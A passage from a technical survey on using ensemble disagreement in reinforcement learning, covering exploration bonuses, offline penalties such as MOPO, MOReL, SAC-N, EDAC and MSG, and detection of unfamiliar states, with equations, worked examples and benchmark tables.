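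*InDRiVE* (2025) still uses disagreement in a latent space, as a reward while a driving agent explores without a task. Training the ensemble does not alter the world model, so that disagreement reflects missing knowledge rather than changes in the latent space. The paper's baselines reward prediction error and random network distillation, with the same inputs, data and training budget. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) names Plan2Explore as a forerunner of its own method, in which a world model's curiosity signal directs a robot to collect images that will improve its vision.

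Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add theory that the earlier work lacked by proving that rewards for information gain shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain about the environment. This matters because an exploration bonus that persists can pull the final policy away from the real task. Their framework combines such rewards with planning over several steps and covers uncertainty about rewards as well as next states. It works with deep ensembles, Gaussian processes or deep kernels, which combine a neural network with a Gaussian process. It did substantially better than the baselines when rewards were sparse or there was no task.

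The proof concerns Bayesian information gain, which an ensemble only approximates. The ensemble's members can also all make the same mistake, in which case their disagreement falls to zero and the agent stops exploring too soon.

### Disagreement as a penalty on fixed data

Exploration methods reward an agent for visiting states where its models disagree, because those visits supply the missing data. An offline agent can't collect new data, so offline methods subtract uncertainty from the reward.

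Yu and colleagues derived such a penalty for MOPO, short for model-based offline policy optimization. Let $J(\pi)$ be the real expected return of a policy $\pi$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ its return in the learned model. The difference comes from the errors the model makes at each step:

$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[G(s,a)\big]$$

Here $G(s,a)$ is the expected true value of the model's predicted next state minus that of the real next state, and the expectation sums over the discounted steps of trajectories inside the model. Nobody knows $G$, but if no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, then

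$$|G(s,a)|\le\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,d(s,a)$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance between the predicted and real distributions of the next state. Now suppose $u(s,a)$ is never smaller than $d(s,a)$. A policy trained in the model with the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda u(s,a),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\gamma r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

will then do at least as well in reality as its penalised return predicts.

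The guarantee is very cautious. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a maximum reward of 1, $\lambda$ is 99, so a model error of 0.01 cancels almost the whole of the largest possible reward. It also needs a $u$ that never underestimates the error, which no ensemble can promise. In practice, Yu and colleagues used a heuristic. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) writes it out as the largest standard deviation that any member predicts:

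$$u_{\text{MOPO}}(s,a)=\max_m\|\sigma_m(s,a)\|$$

MOPO's original penalty uses the ensemble members' own variances, which supposedly measure aleatoric uncertainty, and does not account for how far apart their means are. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that methods of this type typically use ensemble disagreement, which is true of many successors but not of the original penalty. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts MOPO with MOBILE, a later method that penalises uncertainty in the temporal-difference target instead of the next state.

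MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues introduced in the same year, uses the largest distance between any two members' means:

$$u_{\text{MOReL}}(s,a)=\max_{i,j}\|\mu_i(s,a)-\mu_j(s,a)\|$$

If the distance exceeds a threshold, the imagined trajectory ends with a large penalty. MOPO only lowers the reward, so its policy can take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states.

The choice makes a large difference in the earlier example of mixture variance. The three members predicted the same variances on the familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but their means were further apart on the unfamiliar one.

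| Measure | Part of the mixture variance | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues (reward) | Variance of the means | 0.027 | 4.17 |
| Plan2Explore (reward) | Variance of the means, divided by $M-1$ | 0.04 | 6.25 |
| MOPO (penalty) | Largest member standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MOReL (penalty) | Largest gap between means | 0.40 | 5.00 |
| Full mixture standard deviation | Both parts | 0.50 | 2.09 |

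MOPO's penalty does not change in this example. Yet MOPO outperformed earlier offline methods on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data from simulated tasks. Some of that success did not depend on the penalty. Before adding it, Yu and colleagues found that an ordinary model-based algorithm beat Soft Actor-Critic by a wide margin on two offline tasks, even with a single dynamics model.

### Do the penalties track the model's real errors?

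Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the penalties with the squared error of the predicted next state. In a transfer test, they trained models on one D4RL dataset and tested them on data from other policies in the same environment. In a second test, closer to real use, they trained policies inside the model without a penalty, chose the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed the states and actions from their rollouts in the model in the real simulator.

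The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that the penalty correctly orders all predictions from most to least accurate. Hopper is a one-legged jumping robot.

| Penalty | Half-cheetah, transfer | Half-cheetah, exploited model | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| MOReL | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Full mixture standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
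| Variance of the log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| One member's divergence from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The full mixture standard deviation did best, but MOPO's penalty did nearly as well, and one likely reason is that the simulators are deterministic. With no noise to learn, the variance output can only reflect how badly a network fits the transitions, and transitions that are hard to fit in one dataset tend to be hard in another. In a noisy environment, the same penalty would discourage visits to states where transitions are random, even if the model had learned them well. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that offline work of this kind had covered only deterministic environments.

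On half-cheetah, every useful penalty became less accurate when the policy had exploited the model. Training had pushed the policy toward behavior whose returns the model overestimated, and a fixed test set of images involves no such selection. Lu and colleagues conclude that penalties still need to improve at detecting the errors that arise in use.

They also found that errors along an imagined trajectory came in spikes rather than building up steadily, and that the model could return to accurate predictions after a spike. The researchers tested how well the full standard deviation detected the largest errors. The area under the ROC curve was 0.90 for the worst 10% of errors and 0.93 for the worst 1%. But for the worst 1%, the average precision, a summary of how many alarms are correct across thresholds, was only 0.25, because even a good ranking gives many false alarms when serious errors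 are rare.

The penalties were worse at detecting distance from the dataset, with an area under the curve of 0.79 for the 10% of state-action pairs farthest from any recorded pair. This may be an advantage, since a model can be accurate far from its data and a policy may benefit from going there. Methods that forbid unrecorded actions prevent the policy from doing so. However, a low penalty does not prove that a state is familiar.

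Lu and colleagues used these findings to train better policies. They used the full standard deviation, imagined trajectories of 20 steps, compared with at most 5 in MOPO, and an automatic rule for setting the penalty's weight. With the same settings for all 12 datasets, their policies scored 49.0 on average, 43% higher than MOPO's. Tuning the settings separately for each dataset raised the average to 65.2, about the same as the published results for MOReL (64.4) and for COMBO (64.1), a method that makes its value estimates conservative without measuring the model's uncertainty. The MOReL figure comes from a newer version of the data. Separate tuning requires a way to score each policy, which a user with only a fixed dataset may lack.

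The best settings found by the search varied widely across datasets, from 6 to 13 members and from 5 to 47 steps per imagined trajectory. The best penalty was a measure based on the full mixture variance for nine datasets and MOPO's penalty for the other three. Some penalties tend to rise as members are added because they take a maximum over the ensemble, while the full standard deviation stayed much more stable.

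A penalty could rank errors correctly and still fail to produce a good policy. The mixture variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the two had almost the same rank correlations with the errors. But the variance never produced a good policy on Hopper, while on half-cheetah it gave some of the best results. Squaring makes large penalties much larger relative to small ones, and training trades every penalty off against a reward.

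## Value ensembles for learning from fixed data

MOPO and MOReL measure uncertainty with an ensemble of dynamics models. Other offline methods fit Q-functions directly to the recorded transitions, so they need a measure of uncertainty in the estimated long-run value. Like the exploration methods, they use the spread of several Q-functions, but they subtract the spread from an action's estimated value instead of adding it.

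### How overestimates spread through a dataset

Most of these methods have an actor-critic design. The critic is a Q-function, and the actor is a policy network that learns to choose actions with a high value according to the critic. The critic's temporal-difference target uses the actor's choice of next action:

$$y = r + \gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

Training the actor amounts to searching for the action with the highest estimated value, so it favours overestimated actions as Q-learning does, even though the target contains no explicit maximum. The overestimation grows with the number of actions. If every action is worth 0 and the critic's errors are independent draws from a standard Gaussian, the highest estimate averages 1.54 with 10 actions and 2.51 with 100.

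Suppose a recorded transition leads from state 1 to state 2 without a reward. The recorded action in state 2 is worth 5, but the critic estimates a value of 20 for an unrecorded action there. With $\gamma=0.9$, the target for state 1 rises from 4.5 to 18 once the actor prefers the unrecorded action. Because the agent can't try this action, it has no observed outcome to correct the estimate, and the error spreads to every recorded state that leads to state 2.

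The damage can be severe. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) trained Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm designed for online learning, on 18 D4RL datasets from half-cheetah, hopper and walker2d (a two-legged walking robot). Soft Actor-Critic averaged 16.2 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, while a network trained to copy the recorded actions averaged 49.9.

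Many offline methods keep the policy close to the recorded actions. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) instead lowers the estimated values of actions the policy prefers and raises those of recorded actions. An and colleagues object that such methods discourage unrecorded actions whether they are good or bad. If the critics can predict an unrecorded action's value with confidence, an agent that avoids it may miss out on a higher reward.

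### The minimum of several critics

A common remedy in online learning, clipped double Q-learning, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. An and colleagues extended it to $M$ critics. Leaving out a term that rewards randomness in the policy, the target is

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{j=1,\dots,M} Q_j^-(s',a')$$

where $a'$ is the policy's next action and $Q_j^-$ is a slowly updated copy of critic $j$. Every critic trains towards this one number, and the policy also maximises the minimum. They call the method SAC-$N$, with $N$ for the number of critics.

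The minimum works as a lower confidence bound. If the critics' estimates are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected minimum is approximately

$$m - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{M-\pi/8}{M-\pi/4+1}\right)\sigma$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations and $\pi$ is the ordinary circle constant. The formula gives a penalty of $0.60\sigma$ for 2 critics, $1.56\sigma$ for 10 and $3.03\sigma$ for 500.

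For example, suppose the critics' estimates have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for a recorded action, and a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1 for an unrecorded one. With 2 critics, the expected minimums are 9.88 and 10.40, so the agent takes the unrecorded action. With 10 critics, they are 9.69 and 9.44, and it takes the recorded one.

An and colleagues checked this on half-cheetah. With 10 critics, the penalty was much larger for random actions than for actions from the policy that had collected the data, and adding critics widened the gap. SAC-$N$ averaged 84.5 over the 18 datasets, compared with 73.7 for their own run of CQL.

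Increasing the penalty by adding critics takes a lot of compute. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that instead subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of the critics' estimates from its targets, with one multiple for recorded data and another for unfamiliar actions. The method still uses the minimum of the estimates to train the policy, which did best in the paper's experiments, although the mean also gave reasonable results.

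On several hopper datasets, SAC-$N$ needed between 200 and 500 critics. An and colleagues traced this to the critics' slopes, meaning how fast each estimate changes as the action changes. Suppose two critics both estimate 10 for a recorded action, and another action lies 0.5 away. If both estimates rise by 1 per unit of distance, both critics estimate 10.5 for the new action, and taking the minimum imposes no penalty. If one rises and the other falls at that rate, the estimates are 10.5 and 9.5, and the minimum is 9.5.

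More generally, if the critics agree on a recorded action $a$, their variance at a distance $k$ in the direction $w$ is approximately

$$k^2\, w^{\top}\,\mathrm{Var}_j\big(\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big)\,w$$

When all the slopes are similar, this variance is small in at least one direction, and the policy can move that way without a penalty. A very large ensemble may contain a few critics with different slopes by chance. An and colleagues' second method, Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic (EDAC), trains for this difference directly by adding a term to the loss:

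$$\frac{\eta}{M-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos\big(\nabla_a Q_i(s,a),\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two slopes point in the same direction and $-1$ when they point in opposite directions, so minimising this term spreads the slopes out, with a strength set by the weight $\eta$. Large image classifiers often got worse when researchers trained them to disagree, but EDAC rewards disagreement only about how values change as the action moves away from a recorded one. The ordinary loss still pulls the critics' estimates for the recorded action towards the same target.

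EDAC averaged 85.2 and used fewer than 50 critics on every hopper dataset. Its largest gain over SAC-$N$ was on a small dataset of 5,000 transitions in which people moved a pen with a simulated robot hand, where EDAC scored 52.1 and SAC-$N$ scored 9.5. On one of the hopper datasets, Soft Actor-Critic with its usual two critics took 21.4 seconds per 1,000 training steps and used 1.3 gigabytes of memory. EDAC took 30.8 seconds and used 1.8 gigabytes, while 500 plain critics took 44.1 seconds and used 5.1 gigabytes. Having 250 times as many critics only about doubled the running time because small critics run in parallel on a graphics processor.

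These results involved a search over ensemble sizes, which requires some way of scoring the resulting policies. For plain SAC-$N$ on hopper, An and colleagues tried 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 critics.

### Giving uncertain targets less weight

An ensemble can also reduce the influence of a doubtful target without lowering the target itself. Lee, Laskin and colleagues (2021), in *SUNRISE*, trained five actor-critic agents, each with its own targets. They multiplied each squared error by

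$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{T\sigma(s',a')}} + 0.5$$

where $\sigma(s',a')$ is the standard deviation of the five critics' estimates for the next action and $T$ is a constant. The weight is 1 when the critics agree and approaches 0.5 as they diverge. Even a very doubtful target therefore has at least half as much weight as a certain one.

Mai, Mani and Paull (2022), in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty Estimation*, replaced this rule with inverse-variance weighting, which statisticians use for measurements of unequal quality. Each of their five critics outputs a mean and a variance, as in the 2017 method, and the mixture variance $\sigma^2$ gives the weight

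$$w \propto \frac{1}{\gamma^2\sigma^2+\xi}$$

The constant $\xi$ prevents a few targets from dominating. Suppose two targets have discounted variances of 0.1 and 4. With $\xi=0$, the first gets 98% of the weight, and with $\xi=1$ it gets 82%. Under the SUNRISE rule, it could get at most 67%.

Mai and colleagues added the Gaussian negative log-likelihood to their loss so that each critic could also learn which targets are noisy because the environment or the policy is random. They compared the methods in online learning and averaged the return after 200,000 steps over 25 runs.

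| Task | Soft Actor-Critic | Ensemble with exploration bonus | With SUNRISE weights | With inverse-variance method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 371 | 1,337 | 1,423 | 3,009 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,978 | 4,757 | 4,785 | 5,451 |
| Hopper | 1,635 | 2,652 | 2,572 | 2,889 |
| Ant | 985 | 981 | 1,462 | 1,281 |
| Slim humanoid | 1,020 | 1,294 | 1,383 | 2,023 |

The SUNRISE weights made a clear difference only on Ant. On the other four tasks, the ensemble and its exploration bonus accounted for most of SUNRISE's gain over Soft Actor-Critic. The inverse-variance method did better than SUNRISE on every task except Ant, though not always by a clear margin. It did not help on a task whose main difficulty was finding the first reward.

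Weighting is less suited to a fixed dataset. In the earlier example, the only target for state 1 was 18 when it should have been 4.5. The weighted error $w(18-Q)^2$ is lowest at $Q=18$ for any positive $w$. A small weight slows the estimate's movement toward 18 and limits the error's effect on other states that share the network's parameters, but it does not make the estimate conservative. The offline method UWAC nevertheless uses inverse-variance weights, based on uncertainty estimates from Monte Carlo dropout, to discount unfamiliar actions almost entirely.

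### Shared and independent targets

SAC-$N$ and EDAC compute one pessimistic target and train every critic towards it. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found this design throughout the literature and argued that it is unsound. They compared two ways to train an ensemble of Q-functions. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the members' estimates. With shared targets, all members train towards

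$$y = r + \gamma\big[\mu(s',a') - \sigma(s',a')\big]$$

With independent targets, member $i$ trains towards

$$y_i = r + \gamma\,Q_i(s',a')$$

as the heads of Bootstrapped DQN do. In both cases, the policy then maximises a lower confidence bound, $\mu-\sigma$. Independent targets therefore contain no pessimism during training. It enters only when the policy uses the finished estimates.

Ghasemipour and colleagues analysed both versions for infinitely wide networks, in which each prediction is a weighted sum of the training targets plus a remnant of the random starting function. Let $X$ be the recorded state-action pairs, $X'$ the pairs that follow them under the policy, and $R$ the rewards. The matrix $C$ holds the weight of each training target in the prediction for each following pair. Let $Q_i^0$ be member $i$'s starting function, and let

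$$e_i = Q_i^0(X') - C\,Q_i^0(X)$$

be the part of it that remains at the following pairs after one round of fitting. The members differ only in this remnant.

With independent targets, each round of training replaces $Q_i(X')$ with $CR + e_i + \gamma C\,Q_i(X')$. After many rounds, the estimates approach

$$Q_i(X') = B\,(CR+e_i), \qquad B = I + \gamma C + \gamma^2C^2 + \dots$$

The matrix $B$ describes the backup, which carries values from later states to earlier ones. The backup also carries each member's errors, so when members disagree about the value of a state, they come to disagree about the states that lead to it.

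With shared targets, all members fit the same numbers in every round. Their disagreement is therefore always just the spread of $e_i$, however many rounds they train. The penalty for this spread enters the targets, and the backup then carries the penalty to earlier states. The total amounts subtracted from the mean estimate are

$$\text{independent: } \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(B e_i)^2\big]} \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } B\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[e_i^2\big]}$$

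where the squares and roots apply to each entry separately. Independent targets back up the errors and then take a standard deviation, which can't be negative. Shared targets take the standard deviation first and then back it up. Since $B$ can contain negative entries, the result can be a negative penalty, which raises the estimate.

Negative entries are a normal result of extrapolation. A straight line through the values $f(0)$ and $f(1)$ predicts $2f(1)-f(0)$ at $x=2$. If a penalty lowers the target at $x=0$ by 1, the prediction at $x=2$ goes up by 1. Penalizing one action can therefore raise the estimated value of another.

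For a complete example, suppose the remaining errors at two states are independent, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.0, and the backup adds $-0.5$ times the second error to the first. The penalties at the first state are

$$\text{shared: } 0.2 - 0.5\times1.0 = -0.3 \qquad\qquad \text{independent: } \sqrt{0.2^2+(0.5\times1.0)^2}\approx 0.54$$

If the mean estimate without any penalty is 5, shared targets give a "pessimistic" value of 5.3, and independent targets give 4.46.

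Shared targets can also be too cautious. If the backup adds $+0.5$ times the second error, the shared penalty is 0.7, while the independent penalty is still 0.54. The gap grows over many steps. Suppose each of 100 steps contributes an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, every backup weight is positive, and $\gamma=0.99$. The shared penalties add up to about 6.3, but the standard deviation of the summed errors is 0.66 because independent errors partly cancel.

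To test whether negative penalties occur outside a constructed example, Ghasemipour and colleagues generated random datasets of 25 transitions and evaluated a fixed policy with linear models. They ran the simulation 1,000 times and excluded runs in which the estimates could diverge. In 221 runs, shared targets produced a negative penalty, which acts as a bonus, for at least one state-action pair. The states, actions and rewards were random noise, so the result shows that the flaw is easy to produce but does not measure how often it affects real tasks.

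The theory describes practical networks only roughly. Ghasemipour and colleagues also tested a one-dimensional world in which the policy always moves right and the data have a gap in the middle. Values should be uncertain for states to the left of the gap, because the policy must cross it, but not for states to the right. Practical networks with independent targets showed this pattern. But as the networks grew wider under the theorem's assumptions, the variances became very small and the pattern faded. It survived in equally wide networks with a different parameterisation that lets them learn features from the data. In this small world, shared targets also closely approximated the lower bound from independent targets.

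### The maze experiments

Ghasemipour and colleagues built an offline algorithm, MSG (Model Standard-deviation Gradients), on independent targets. Its policy maximises $\mu+\beta\sigma$, usually with $\beta=-4$ or $-8$. MSG can also include a penalty like CQL's, weighted by $\alpha$.

The most demanding tests used D4RL's antmaze tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to walk from one corner of a maze to the opposite corner and gets a reward only near the goal. The recorded robots followed arbitrary paths, so the agent has to join parts of different recordings into a new route. The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached the goal.

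| Task | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 members | MSG, 64 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| antmaze-medium-play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| antmaze-medium-diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| antmaze-large-play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| antmaze-large-diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids estimating values for unrecorded actions, held the previous best results on most of these tasks. The IQL and CQL figures come from their original papers, while Ghasemipour and colleagues chose the best of several settings of $\beta$ and $\alpha$ for MSG on each task. Tuning alone probably doesn't explain MSG's wide margin on the large mazes with 64 members. With four members on antmaze-large-play, its lead over IQL is smaller than the reported spread of 14.7.

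They then changed two lines of the code so that the members shared a target, either the minimum or the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Both versions failed completely on the medium and large mazes, with 4 members and with 64. Each setting had only two runs, but the failure was consistent across settings.

Others had the same difficulty with shared minimums. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) reports that neither SAC-$N$ nor EDAC achieved a result above zero on antmaze. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists scores of 0 for both methods on the medium and large mazes.

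The experiments do not show why shared targets failed. One possible cause is that the maze agents received the bonuses that the theorem allows, but nobody measured this. Another is excessive caution, since the route is long and a penalty at every step could outweigh a single distant reward. Both explanations follow from the same formula and are reasons to use independent targets.

The evidence on the simpler Gym tasks is mixed. With four members, the shared minimum did as well as MSG, but sharing the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation did worse than using a single network. With 64 members, the shared minimum got much worse on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG stayed stable. But An and colleagues had obtained excellent results on the same three robots with a shared minimum after choosing the number of critics for each dataset, so the method can evidently work when its pessimism is tuned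 to the task.

Ghasemipour and colleagues found that disagreement alone was not always enough for MSG, which could also need the extra CQL-style penalty in two situations. One was a narrow dataset, such as recordings of experts only. If the data contain no bad actions, the members have little basis for predicting where one would lead, so their disagreement is a poor guide. The other was a robot with chaotic dynamics, such as hopper or walker2d, where a small deviation from the recorded behaviour can cause a fall, so it is safer to stay near the data.

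On antmaze-large-play, the best setting with 64 members used no extra penalty, while the best setting with four members used one. Very small ensembles generally benefited more from the penalty. MSG copied the recorded actions for its first 50,000 training steps, and *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* describes this dependence on imitation as a drawback.

### Cheaper ensembles

Ghasemipour and colleagues kept their networks small enough to train 64 of them on one graphics processor. In a separate set of control tasks, each network had about one-sixtieth as many parameters as the competing methods' networks. MSG matched or beat those methods on every task except making a humanoid robot run, which seemed to need a larger network. A substitute for the full ensemble that takes less computation would therefore help anyone who wants many large networks.

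They tested three substitutes from supervised learning. A multi-head ensemble shares all layers except the last. MIMO (multi-input multi-output) feeds $M$ copies of the input into one network and reads $M$ predictions from its output. BatchEnsemble, described earlier, makes small adjustments to a shared set of weights for each member. The table shows training speed relative to a single critic with a CQL-style penalty, where 0.5 means half as many training steps per second.

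| Ensemble | 4 members | 64 members |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Multi-head | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| MIMO | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.72 | 0.29 |

Training with 64 separate networks was about nine times slower than with one. BatchEnsemble saves memory but not much computation, because updating the policy still requires a separate pass through the network for every member. Four separate networks were already practical, however. They trained more than twice as fast as the experimenters' version of CQL, with speeds of 0.64 and 0.27 respectively.

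On the Gym tasks, the substitutes were competitive, and BatchEnsemble did best among them. On the medium and large mazes, all three failed with most settings, whether they had 4 members or 64. Bootstrapped DQN had explored well with ten heads on a shared trunk, so members that share layers can still disagree usefully in reinforcement learning. But an exploring agent can correct a head's mistake by acting on it. If shared layers make all members overestimate the same unrecorded action, an offline agent cannot detect the error through disagreement or new data.

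Another way to save time is to keep the networks separate and train fewer of them on larger batches. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) does this with SAC-$N$ and calls the result LB-SAC. On a dataset from the four-legged robot without a maze, LB-SAC scored 126.1 with 10 critics, compared with 121.5 for SAC-$N$ with 50 and 120.4 for EDAC with 10. It trained in less than a fifth of the time either of them took, but used slightly more memory. This result doesn't show whether larger batches fix the failures in mazes.

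### Methods since 2022 with and without large ensembles

Later work supports the finding that large ensembles perform better on the mazes. *Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines a Q-ensemble with a policy that generates actions by gradually removing noise. It reports these scores for different ensemble sizes.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
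|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| antmaze-medium-play | 50.2 | 84.0 | 87.2 | 83.6 | 91.4 |
| antmaze-medium-diverse | 67.2 | 71.8 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 91.6 |
| antmaze-large-play | 48.2 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 71.8 | 81.2 |
| antmaze-large-diverse | 58.8 | 43.2 | 69.0 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Average | 56.1 | 63.3 | 74.0 | 80.0 | 85.2 |

Increasing the ensemble from 4 members to 64 added 11.2 points on average, and 28.8 on antmaze-large-play. Ensemble size matters less for image classifiers, which only average their members' predictions. An offline policy searches for actions with a high lower confidence bound, and with few members it can more easily find an action on which they agree by chance.

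Methods without a large ensemble can also solve the mazes. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* proposes SAC-RND, which uses random network distillation to penalise unfamiliar actions, and reports results comparable to those of ensembles. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* proposes ReBRAC, which keeps its policy close to the recorded actions. The table gives the ReBRAC paper's comparison on two mazes.

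| Method | Large ensemble? | antmaze-umaze (smallest maze) | antmaze-medium-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | No | 83.3 | 64.6 |
| SAC-RND | No | 97.0 | 38.5 |
| ReBRAC | No | 97.8 | 84.0 |
| RORL | Yes | 97.7 | 76.3 |
| MSG | Yes | 97.9 | 85.9 |

ReBRAC's scores are within the margin of error of MSG's on both mazes. SAC-RND did well on the smallest maze but varied widely on the medium one, with a reported spread of 29.4. A careful constraint on the policy can thus replace much of what the ensemble provides, at least when the recorded actions contain the pieces of a good route. Unlike the single-model method with artificial rewards described earlier, however, the constraint gives users no uncertainty estimate to inspect.

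Shared pessimistic targets also remain in use. Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, train all critics towards

$$y = r+\gamma\Big[\min_j Q_j(s',a')-\alpha\,\sigma(s',a')\Big]$$

With two critics, the minimum equals the mean minus the standard deviation (computed by dividing by $M$, not $M-1$). Soffair and Katz subtract a further $\alpha$ standard deviations, so their target is the mean minus $(1+\alpha)$ standard deviations, the form that Ghasemipour and colleagues criticised. They nevertheless report consistent improvements. In online learning, $\alpha=0.2$ raised average returns by 18.5% for TD3, an actor-critic algorithm with two critics, and by 18.8% for Soft Actor-Critic. In offline learning, they added the penalty to TD3+BC, a version of TD3 that also imitates the recorded actions, and again report gains.

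Their offline tests used four simulated robots and no mazes, and imitation already kept the policy near the data. Shared targets had previously caused the least trouble under these conditions. The offline baselines were TD3+BC, SAC+BC, MCQ and CQL, none of which trains an ensemble with independent targets.

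## Detecting unfamiliar states in trained agents

An offline agent uses disagreement during training to avoid actions that its data don't support, but disagreement could also be useful after training. A trained agent chooses an action even in a state unlike any it has encountered, and a reliable warning would let its operators stop it or take over. Of the uses of disagreement in reinforcement learning, this is the most similar to the original tests on unknown images.

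### Value networks in altered environments

In *Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) trained Q-learning agents in one version of an environment and then moved them to increasingly different versions. One environment was a 12-by-4 grid, divided into two rooms by a wall with two gaps. During training, the agent always started on the left and had to reach a goal on the right. Seven altered versions moved the starting area right and the goal area left, one column at a time, until the two had swapped places. The other environment was LunarLander, in which the agent lands a rocket on a pad. The pad was in the upper left during training, and five altered versions moved it in steps towards the lower right.

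The agents estimated uncertainty in three ways. Some had ten value heads on shared layers, like Bootstrapped DQN, and others added random prior functions to these heads. A third group used Monte Carlo dropout, with 40 or 80 passes through the network. For the agents with heads, the uncertainty $u$ was the variance of the ten outputs. An agent flagged a state as unfamiliar if

$$u > \bar u + \sigma_u$$

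where $\bar u$ and $\sigma_u$ are the mean and standard deviation of the uncertainty on training states. If those uncertainties followed a Gaussian, the rule would wrongly flag about 16% of familiar states, which is too many for a practical alarm.

Sedlmeier and colleagues scored the detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of unfamiliar states that raise an alarm). Heads with random priors did best on LunarLander, with an F1 of up to 0.903 in the most altered version. For comparison, a detector that flags every state scores 0.667 when half the states are unfamiliar. The heads' scores generally rose as the environment changed more. Dropout's scores varied widely and had no clear relation to the size of the change.

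The difference between the methods emerged during training. As they learned, the agents with heads developed a wider gap between their uncertainty in the training version and in a strongly altered version, while the agents with dropout did not. Lockwood and Si consider dropout a poor fit for reinforcement learning in general, because the training targets keep changing.

In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) reached a less favourable conclusion about ensembles. They wanted an uncertainty estimate that would help an agent learn quickly, cope with mild changes and flag environments it can't handle. The last two aims can conflict, since an agent that flags every change will also flag those it could have handled. No agent can generalise to every new environment, so they argue that its uncertainty should rise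 where its performance falls.

One study added four methods for estimating uncertainty to a deep Q-network and trained the agents on three small control tasks, including LunarLander. Two were dropout and ensembles. The third, deep kernel learning, combines a neural network with a Gaussian process. The fourth, an evidential network, estimates how common similar states were during training.

| Method | Uncertainty falls with training | Epistemic sampling beats aleatoric sampling | Detects unfamiliar states |
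|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | No | Yes | No |
| Ensemble | No | Yes | No |
| Deep kernel learning | No | Does not separate the two | Yes |
| Evidential network | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For an ensemble, epistemic sampling means following one randomly chosen member, much as Bootstrapped DQN does, while aleatoric sampling means drawing each action's value from the predicted noise. Following a random member led to faster learning and to higher rewards in mildly altered environments. The ensemble therefore helped with exploration and generalisation, although it failed at detecting unfamiliar states.

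The evidential network succeeded because it converts the density of training data around a state into an approximate count $n$. Its final estimate mixes a fixed prior with what the network has learned:

$$\frac{1\times\text{prior} + n\times\text{learned estimate}}{1+n}$$

The learned estimate has 99% of the weight when $n=99$, but when $n=0.01$, the prior has 99%, and it is deliberately very uncertain. A plain ensemble has no similar mechanism to make its members disagree far from the data.

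To create unfamiliar states, Sedlmeier and colleagues moved a goal or a landing pad, while Charpentier and colleagues replaced the whole state with random noise in their main detection test. The best detector in the Sedlmeier study also had random priors. Because the studies differ in several ways, it is unclear which difference mattered. In further tests with milder changes, Charpentier and colleagues found that altered actions were the hardest to detect for all four methods.

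### Agents that learn only from their current policy

A deep Q-network stores old transitions and continues to train on them. PPO, a baseline for PETS, trains only on transitions its current policy has just collected. It trains a policy network and a value network, which estimates how much reward the policy will collect from a given state. If the policy stops visiting some states, both networks can forget how to handle them.

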